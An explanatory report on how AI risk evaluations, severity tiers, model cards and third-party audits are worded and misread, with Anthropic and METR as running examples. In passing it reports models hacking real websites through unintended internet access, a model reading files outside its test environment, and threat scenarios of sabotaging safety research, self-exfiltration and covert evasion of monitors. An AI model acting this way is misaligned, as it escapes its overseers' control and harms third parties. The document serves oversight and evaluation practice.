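A low attack success rate can mean that the model is incapable of the harmful task, or that it is capable but its safeguards held. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test and report both the model's abilities without safeguards and the system's behaviour with them.

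Researchers estimated both knowledge and compliance for four models that are now well out of date. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough to get past the filters. Then they rewrote the questions as plainly dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar compliance scores, both below 15%, but o1 had answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 45%. If an attacker found a way around the safeguards, o1 would be more dangerous.

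A buyer who plans to use only the protected version may still lose that protection. A new jailbreak could defeat the safeguards, or the buyer might move to a cheaper service that runs the same model without the provider's filters. Samadi notes that readers who see only the protected result may credit the model with safety that comes from the safeguards around it.

Developers have a better objection when they say that a detailed account of what an unprotected model can do might help people misuse it. Bowen and colleagues' minimum standard allows for this by letting developers disclose only whether the model exceeded a danger threshold set in advance. Government institutes would get access to the unprotected model to check the disclosure.

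Someone has to decide how much risk is too much. AISI proposes estimating risk with a model of real misuse that uses attackers' effort and the results of tests of the AI system's dangerous abilities. Red-teamers assess each safeguard separately, since testing them all at once is often impractical, and then combine their estimates. Under this proposal, the developer compares the model's estimate of risk with a limit chosen beforehand. If the estimate later rises above the limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards or changes how it offers the system.

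The effort an attack requires is a better starting point for describing residual risk than the success rate alone. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker needs 1,000 independent attempts on average, which takes about 17 hours at one minute each. If the provider also closes accounts after ten suspicious attempts, the attacker needs about 100 accounts as well, even though the success rate per attempt is unchanged. How many people would give up at that point is largely a matter of judgement, but a regulator can question a stated judgement more easily than an unexplained "0.1%".

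### Putting the number in a sentence

Because people quote scores without the pages around them, the conditions should be in the same sentence as the number. The counts come first, then the percentage and its interval, then who tried, how, and with which safeguards. If there is a result without safeguards, it can follow in a sentence of the same form. For a new test of the bank's agent, the writer might put:

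"Twelve of 400 separately devised attempts to make the agent send an unauthorised payment succeeded (3%; 95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%). Six professional testers spent two weeks writing to the agent in Spanish, with all the bank's safeguards on. They ran each attempt once, with up to ten messages, and a person checked every outcome."

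## Severity tiers in model cards and risk reports

Developers of the most capable AI models often state their safety verdicts as severity tiers, such as "low" or "high". These tiers are easy to remember, and they can cover risks that nobody can quantify, such as the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon. But developers use the same words for different things, and a reader who mistakes one scale for another can get the verdict backwards.

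### Capability, residual risk and benchmark grades

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its tiers on what a model can do. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one needs them during development too. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry and released it with extra safeguards, although it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

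OpenAI used "High" differently in the framework's first version, from December 2023. The tiers then rated risk both before and after safeguards, and OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was "Medium" or lower. Anyone who learned the scale then would take "High" to mean that a model is too dangerous to release.

Anthropic has separate tiers for capability and residual risk. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches "CB-2" if it could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic's residual risk ratings, such as "very low", also take its safeguards into account.

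The two kinds of tier can rank threats in opposite orders. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic judged that its best model knew a great deal about biology and chemistry, but rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" with safeguards in place. It judged that the model could not yet help well-resourced groups develop new weapons, but rated the risk from new weapons higher, at "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A likely reason is that new weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19, and Anthropic calls the threat inherently uncertain.

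Directly below these ratings, Anthropic described the risk from all of its priority threats as "low", including three it had just rated "very low" or "very low but not negligible". It therefore used "low" both for one tier and for the whole bottom of the scale.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades systems from "Poor" to "Excellent" by how often their replies break its rules. In version 1.0, most grades are relative to a reference system based on two small open models. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference, "Very Good" means fewer than half as many, and "Excellent" means violations in under 0.1% of replies. A "Good" system therefore breaks the rules about as often as some small models from 2024 when given single messages like those in the test.

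| Scale | What the tier describes | What better safeguards do to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" | Harm the model could make possible | Nothing |
| Anthropic's "very low" and "low" | Catastrophic risk that remains | Lower it |
| AILuminate's "Poor" to "Excellent" | How often replies break the benchmark's rules | Improve it |

A single model could be rated "High", "low" and "Good". But if three suppliers each offered the bank a model with a different one of these ratings, its board might rank the "Good" model first and reject the "High" one.

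The same word can also have different meanings within one document. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses "low" for the risk from automated AI research, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, and the severity of one incident in which the model read files outside its test environment. Anthropic had used "low" differently on the launch page for the earlier Fable 5, to describe the model's level of misaligned behaviour in an automated assessment. That rating covers how the model acted in tests but not how much harm it could do.

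### Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk

Since 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that its models will take misaligned actions, which go against their developers' intentions, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. It first rated this risk in a pilot report (2025) and did so again in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Mythos Preview.

| Date of assessment | Main model | Anthropic's rating |
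|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Low |
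| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

In April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen but kept the same tier and noted the increase only in the clause after it, so anyone who quoted the tier alone would have reported no change. In August, Anthropic changed the tier mainly because it had become less sure of its assessment.

Anthropic had also changed its definition of the danger it was rating. The February definition included models that make "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. The August definition excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Readers therefore can't tell from the two tiers how much the risk, as defined in February, changed.

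When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, the summary at the front of its *System Card* (2026) rated the alignment risk "low", while the detailed section rated it "very low". The summary was wrong, and it is where most people would look for the rating. Anthropic corrected several other errors in the card two days later, but did not correct the summary until the revision of 25 June.

The faulty sentence stated that the assessment "remains that risk is low". Someone who remembered April's "very low" might have noticed the contradiction, but a new reader had no reason to suspect an error. The card also rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons "low", and there the word was correct. If each tier had come with a definition or a range, a proofreader could have checked the rating against it.

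The error overstated the risk, so it was on the safe side, but it shows how much can depend on one word. In August, Anthropic made the same change on purpose. Senior people inside the company had argued for and against it, and the decision made headlines, including Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### How Anthropic reached "low" in August

Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, and much of it is an argument about misalignment. The company defines misalignment broadly, as anything happening inside a model that could affect its output and that a fully informed person would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published principles for the model. The risk is the total catastrophic harm expected from misalignment after safeguards.

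The argument starts from the premise that current models lack strong "covert capabilities", which are abilities to plan or act without leaving signs that monitors would catch. Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. For each kind, the risk is

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total is the sum of the three. Anthropic puts words in place of numbers, and thezvi goes through them claim by claim.

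| Kind of misalignment | Before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and present in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and limited to particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

A "low" expected harm becomes a "very low" risk when multiplied by the small chance that safeguards fail to prevent it. The case also depends on two other claims. The first is that the company has thought of enough ways a catastrophe could happen, of which it lists eight, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. The second is that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low, so the analysis can concentrate on misalignment that arises by accident.

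Anthropic concluded that these arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It chose "low" instead because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

The incidents matter to the argument because much of it relies on Anthropic noticing bad behaviour. thezvi points out that in one of the company's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it searched its records after a similar failure at OpenAI. This is evidence against the claim that monitors would catch a misaligned model, and it gave the company a stronger reason to raise the rating than general uncertainty did.

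thezvi also objects that "very low" couldn't have been right even if every claim were true. If the risk from deliberate misalignment is "low", a total that includes it can't be lower. Anthropic could reply that "very low" covered accidental misalignment only. In that case, the headline needed to say so, since a catastrophe would be just as bad if someone had caused the misalignment on purpose.

The argument is also less secure than the multiplication suggests, because its parts can fail together. Anthropic acknowledges that if models have strong covert capabilities, many of its other claims fail too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if the models lack such capabilities and 5% if they have them. Someone who is 99% sure the models lack these capabilities should put the overall chance at about 0.15%. Someone who is 90% sure should put it at about 0.6%,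 roughly four times as high.

Doubt about an argument can be a sound reason to raise a risk rating. But a board that sees a rating raised to "low" can't tell whether Anthropic has found its models more dangerous, which would call for stronger safeguards, or its own evidence weaker, which would call for more investigation.

### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

Other fields that deal with uncertain dangers rate likelihood and confidence separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has a scale for each. On its likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees.

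US intelligence agencies follow a 2015 directive with similar scales. It defines "very unlikely" as 5–20%, a different range from the IPCC's. The directive also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse "we have high confidence" with "this is highly likely".

If Anthropic had rated risk and confidence on separate scales, its August verdict might have read, "We estimate that the risk is very low. We have less confidence in this estimate than in June, because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests." Readers could then have seen whether the risk estimate or the confidence in it had changed. February's "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" partly separated the two, but headlines and later summaries tend to keep the tier and drop the uncertainty.

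Even with a second scale, low confidence can make a "very low" estimate untenable, as the invented figures show, and a writer could hide a serious doubt behind a reassuring first sentence. To avoid this, the writer can give the estimate twice, once assuming the argument holds and once allowing for the chance that it fails. The August report partly does this, since Anthropic gives both "very low" and "low", but only "low" became the verdict.

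### How readers interpret words for probability

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, later asked colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled that their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

David Budescu and colleagues have studied how the public interprets the IPCC's probability terms. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), they gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each conveyed. The answers varied widely and were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when volunteers could look up the official definitions. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014)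 found the same pattern among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Answers came closer to the official meaning when the sentence itself included the numerical range.

Numerical ranges help readers much more when they appear beside the verbal label. In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the US intelligence scale on 924 people. When the range followed the word in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time on average, compared with 32% when readers had no ranges. Putting the ranges in a table that opened in a new window, or in a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, gave no substantial improvement. Defining "low" in an appendix or a separate policy document would therefore probably do little for most readers of a risk report.

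These experiments tested only words for likelihood. "Low risk" also involves the size of the harm, so readers can disagree about that too. After reading Anthropic's evidence, thezvi was inclined to call the risk "medium" and noted that no strict definition separates the tiers. Without one, nobody can tell whether thezvi and Anthropic disagree about the danger or about what the word means.

Writers can't just borrow the existing probability ranges. The lowest band is 0–1% on the IPCC's scale and 1–5% on the intelligence scale, but few people would call a 1% chance of a global catastrophe "very low". A scale for such risks needs several bands below 1%, but few experts could choose between them with much confidence.

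### Tiers that put risks in the wrong order

Many organisations assign tiers using a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each box has a tier. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher tier.

Suppose the bank expects no single loss above $100 million and uses a four-box grid. A risk is "low" if its yearly likelihood is below 50% and the loss would be below $50 million. It is "medium" if only one is above its limit, and "high" if both are.

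| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Tier | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks customer files | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| The agent gives customers wrong advice | 65% | $10 million | Medium | $6.5 million |

The bank would deal with the wrong advice first, although the leak has more than twice the expected loss. The matrix produces the wrong order because it gives every risk within a box the same rating. The leak is fairly near both limits, but this doesn't raise its rating because it crosses neither. The wrong advice is rated higher because it crosses one limit, even though the loss is small.

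Both risks come from a pattern that Cox used to show how badly a matrix can rank risks. If the likelihood and the loss, each as a share of its maximum, always add up to 0.75, every risk this matrix rates "medium" has a smaller expected loss than every risk it rates "low", so the bank would do better choosing at random. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of risks.

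The trouble is greatest when frequent problems tend to be minor and rare ones severe. This is often true of AI systems, whose risks range from rude replies to help with weapons. Tiers based on severity alone have the opposite fault to counting failures, because they put every grave harm at the top, however unlikely. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expected Harm* that current safety evaluations mostly rely on severity and neglect likelihood.

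Expected loss isn't the only reasonable way to rank risks. A bank that could survive ten losses of $10 million but not one of $35 million should worry about the leak even more than the table suggests. When a writer has usable estimates of likelihood and loss, as here, the verdict should include them. The tier then only summarizes them, and the reader can see when it misleads.

### What model cards and system cards leave out

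A reader who doubts a tier would look for the evidence in the rest of the document, but it is often missing. *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI* (2024), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, shows that developers on Hugging Face filled in the training section most consistently. Fewer than one in five cards had a completed limitations section, and the same was true of evaluation. Most of those cards come from small projects, but Puhlfürß and colleagues found no security information in any of the ten cards they examined, which suggests that better-known models have gaps too.

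Buyers of agents get even less information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Leon Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no results from their own safety testing, and only four agents had their own system card. A developer may have published a long card for the underlying model, but the bank can't learn from it what happens once the agent has tools and access to accounts.

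Even the longest cards can omit some of the evidence behind their verdicts. In the Fable 5 card, which runs to more than 300 pages, the model beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but one of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, so those tests could no longer show that the model was safely below the danger level. Anthropic instead relied on its staff's experience with the model and on measures of how fast the company's research was going. It published only some of those measures, for competitive reasons.

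As an unusual check on the August report, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. The review called the section candid overall but, as The Next Web reports, found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment. The review took 24 minutes, and a model from the same company is hardly an independent auditor, but it had access to material outsiders lack. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.

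Outside human reviewers have also disputed tiers. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with the February report's rating of "very low but not negligible" for sabotage, but found that the report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. This disagreement is useful to a board, which would otherwise see two similar ratings and assume they rest on similar evidence.

### The case for tiers

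For some dangers, nobody can honestly give a probability instead of a tier. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate, and tests can't reproduce the event. In the August report, Anthropic wrote that its staff had no consensus on a specific likelihood for the dangers of automated research. If the company had averaged their guesses and published "0.3%", readers would probably have mistaken the figure for a measurement.

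Words can also express a comparison when experts agree that a model is riskier than the last one but not on the probability for either. Anthropic's "very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview" does this well, and the comparison is arguably more informative than "very low."

The strongest reason to have tiers is that people can agree in advance on what each one requires. Anthropic found it difficult to tell whether Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities, so it treated the model as if it did and applied that tier's safeguards, including filters that check conversations in real time and a reward programme for people who find ways around them. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent. Both companies could act even though the evidence might never show whether their models had the capabilities in question.

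This works only if the company keeps to the agreement. thezvi expects developers to adjust a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act when a model stays below a threshold but is obviously dangerous. A company that behaves like this may make good decisions, but outsiders can no longer use its tiers to predict what it will do next.

The agreement is hardest to uphold when a result falls near a threshold. In a test of political influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Reporting "inconclusive" is more honest than forcing a yes or no, just as "not analysed" is better than "clean" for a skill that nobody scanned.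 But it leaves open whether the safeguards for the higher tier apply. If the company decides that only after seeing the result, it will be tempted to choose the answer that requires fewer safeguards.

### What a usable tier needs

The writer first has to name what the tier rates, including the harm, the period and whether safeguards are on. "High capability" and "low residual risk" are much harder to confuse than "high" and "low". If the experts can give a range, the writer should put it in brackets next to the tier each time it appears. If they can't, the writer can describe the evidence that would move the rating up or down, or compare the risk with one the reader already knows.

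Confidence needs its own sentence, with a reason. So does the action that the tier triggers, since this is what a decision maker most needs and what outsiders can later check. For the bank's agent, a verdict might be:

"With the bank's safeguards on, the risk of an unauthorised payment above $10,000 in the next year is medium (5–20%). We have low confidence in this range because we tested the agent for only two weeks. At this tier, an employee must approve every payment, and that rule stays in place if further tests are inconclusive."

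The developer must also keep the scale the same or tell readers when it changes. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that its models may give such groups significant help but says they don't meet the new threshold. The models may well have met the old threshold. Anthropic had reasons to want a more precise definition, but for at least one report it could have rated its models under both definitions, so that readers could tell whether a different rating came from a change in the models or in the wording.

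## Coverage statements in third-party audits

A coverage statement describes how much work went into a risk rating and how much of the system was examined. A board can't learn either from a rating of "low" alone. Outside auditors need to write coverage statements as much as developers do, because "independently audited" could describe a team that spent months inside a company or one that spent a week reading material the company sent.

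### The parts of a coverage statement

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state which risks the auditors assessed, what they left out and why. The AAIMES Network is an international group of government bodies that test AI. Its guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, adds the purpose of the test, the exact version and settings tested, the methods, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. The table shows the main parts of such a statement for the invented test of the bank's agent.

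| Part | Entry for the bank's agent |
|---|---|
| System version | Version 2.1, with the developer's filters on |
| Risks examined | Replies with forbidden content |
| Methods | 300 single messages in English; a person read every reply |
| Time | Two testers, two weeks |
| Access | API only; no internal records |
| Exclusions, with reasons | Other languages and longer conversations (no time); actions taken with tools (the developer refused access) |
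| Reliance on the company's word | The developer told us that customers get this same version, and we did not check |
| Evidence withheld from the public | None; the developer read a draft and asked for no cuts |

Different reasons for exclusions call for different responses. If the testers ran out of time, the bank can pay for more testing. If the developer refused access, more money won't help, and the bank should ask why the developer refused. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditors in other fields do.

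Readers are likely to underestimate how much an auditor relied on the company's word. METR's preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research (METR, September 2026) relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of API access. It disclosed all of this, and also that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Someone who read only the words "independent evaluation" would probably have assumed that METR did much more testing.

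### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) summarise an audit's depth in one term. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | Problems auditors can detect | Problems they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions and some non-public information about one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
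| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the inside of key systems, internal documents and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; practice that differs from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers |
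| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied encryption |

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's tests and verify that the model they examined is the one customers get, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 is for cases where even those assumptions require too much trust, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They roughly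 estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more.

The team that tested the bank's agent had only public information and the same access as customers, so its work would not meet even the lowest level.

Higher levels also guard better against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which auditors are right about the part they examined but readers draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, auditors may find the public product well controlled while the company's own staff use a riskier version with wider permissions. Or a company may protect its API well but store the model itself carelessly, so a thief could run it without safeguards.

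An assurance level describes the auditor's work, not the safety of the system. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Some readers will take "high assurance" to mean "very safe", much as they might misread OpenAI's "High" or AILuminate's "Good". The level is least likely to be misread in a sentence about the auditors, such as "We relied mostly on the company's statements, so our assurance is limited (AAL-1)."

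Access also isn't enough when no one has a method for assessing a risk. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor with full access could confirm that a company followed its own release process but still be unable to answer that question. A single confidence level for the whole audit would hide this difference, so auditors should state their confidence in each conclusion separately.

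### What a careful sample conclusion leaves out

Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for each level. The one for AAL-1 begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access" and reports that the auditors "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." This is far better than "pass" because it gives the duration and the access, and because it claims only what the auditors found, which stays true even if somebody later discovers such an ability.

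A statement that an audit found "no evidence" would be true even if the auditors had barely looked. It could follow ten attempts or ten thousand, by novices or experts, with the safety filters on or off.

The words "reliably" and "novel" narrow the claim more than a hurried reader may notice. Suppose the system writes a working attack once in every 20 tries. Few people would call that reliable, but an attacker who makes 20 independent tries has a 64% chance of at least one success. An attacker also may not need anything novel, since known attacks still work on organisations that haven't installed the fixes.

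The sentence also omits the version, the exclusions and what the auditors took on trust. Some of this would appear elsewhere in the audit report, but people quote conclusions alone. With invented details, a fuller version might be:

"Over three weeks in October 2026, two security specialists asked version 3.2, with its filters off, to write attacks on 40 unpublished software flaws. They tried each flaw once through the API, and no attack worked (the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 7%). We did not have time to test whether the system helps with known flaws. The company told us that customers will get the same version, but we did not check this."

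The longer version reports the same kind of result as the original but is less reassuring, because readers can now see that the result is based on only forty attempts.

### Agreeing with a conclusion and finding it proved

An auditor may agree with a company's verdict but find that the company's evidence doesn't establish it. METR reached that position in May 2026 on a section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

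Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes the survey. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

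Five of the 16 participants at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but noted that following up only on worrying answers could make the results look more reassuring. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to help rule a danger level in or out.

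METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model wasn't capable enough to automate a dangerous field of research, and because there were no credible reports of it doing so after months of public use. Without this other evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

METR kept these judgements separate by rating each major claim on the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis and its own agreement with the claim. In the updated version of the review, METR agreed that the risk was very low and rated the information "sufficient", but found "significant issue(s)" with the analysis. It was "uncertain" about the step in the argument from a model being unable to fully automate research to it posing little risk. AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction.

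Anthropic's board needs both METR's agreement and its criticism. The criticism gives the board a reason to ask for a better survey, which matters because the same weak method could give the wrong answer about the next model. Without the agreement, readers might have thought the current model was dangerous.

Nobody could have had months of evidence from public use when Anthropic decided to release the model. In March, METR had relied partly on similar evidence when it agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", and had said it would be less confident without it. Such evidence arrives too late for a release decision, and it is never available for a model that a company uses only internally. A verdict should therefore state which evidence existed when the company made its decision and which arrived later.

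A verdict with two findings is longer, and a headline writer may keep only one of them. Stating both in a single sentence makes this less likely: "We agree that the risk is very low, but mainly because of evidence that is not in the company's report."

### When the public can't see the evidence

Auditors with deep access see material that the company won't let them publish. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why Anthropic has begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The company says it can't share everything publicly because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to examine that information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions in the company's place.

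Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, with a total effort of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The assessment resembles AAL-2 in time and access, but it covered one question rather than the whole company.

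METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, the figure was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

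Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

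The loss is greater because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, whereas if Anthropic had withheld a simple measurement, they would only have had to trust METR to copy it correctly.

A redaction statement is useful only alongside an account of what the reviewers could access. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, stated that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions. They also called the review "relatively lightweight" because they had worked solely from Anthropic's internal report. A reader who compared only the redactions would trust this review more than the November assessment, even though METR saw far more for that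 assessment, because it could publish less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four AI companies, has the most helpful kind of statement. It states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except in the cases it marks.

Companies can also make a public verdict sound more certain than the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2."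 In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" is consistent with a factor of 1.97, but most readers would have imagined a lower, more settled figure. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor attest that the company's public summary is fair. The auditor should check the summary's level of confidence as well as its facts.

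Some people who need the evidence could see it without it being published. Brundage and colleagues would let regulators read the full report in some cases, and the AAIMES Network suggests sharing more with trusted bodies than with the public. A British parliamentary committee is now seeking this kind of access. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to give it the unredacted assessment, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and a committee of politicians isn't a technical regulator. But if nobody outside Anthropic and METR can see the evidence, the public has only their word for how strong it is.

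### What readers believe an audit promises

Financial auditors distinguish between two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance, the standard for a company's annual accounts, is high but not absolute, and the auditor gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fairly presented. For limited assurance, the auditor does much less work, mainly asking questions and analysing the figures, and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. The AAL-1 sample conclusion has the same negative form. International standards require limited-assurance reports to state explicitly that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

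Many people expect more from financial audits than auditors provide. Some believe, for example, that a clean opinion means there is no fraud or that the company won't fail. Researchers call this the expectation gap. Brenda Porter's *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993) used surveys in New Zealand and attributed about 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations. Another 50% came from duties that the public could reasonably expect but that professional standards didn't require, and 16% from auditors who fell short of the standards. If AI auditing is similar, better wording can correct only the unreasonable expectations, and closing the rest of the gap requires auditors to do more or better work.

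Standard-setters tried longer reports. In 1988, the American profession expanded its standard report to explain what auditors and managers are each responsible for, and Britain followed in 1993. The results were mixed:

- David Hatherly, John Innes and Tom Brown, in *The Expanded Audit Report* (1991), found that the longer text changed readers' views on matters it explained. It also made them more satisfied about matters it didn't mention, which the researchers took for a halo effect.
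- Gary Monroe and David Woodliff (1994) found in Australia that new wording removed some differences between the beliefs of auditors and other people, but created new ones.
- Anna Gold and colleagues, in *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012), compared a report containing the full explanations with the opinion alone. The explanations didn't narrow the gap.

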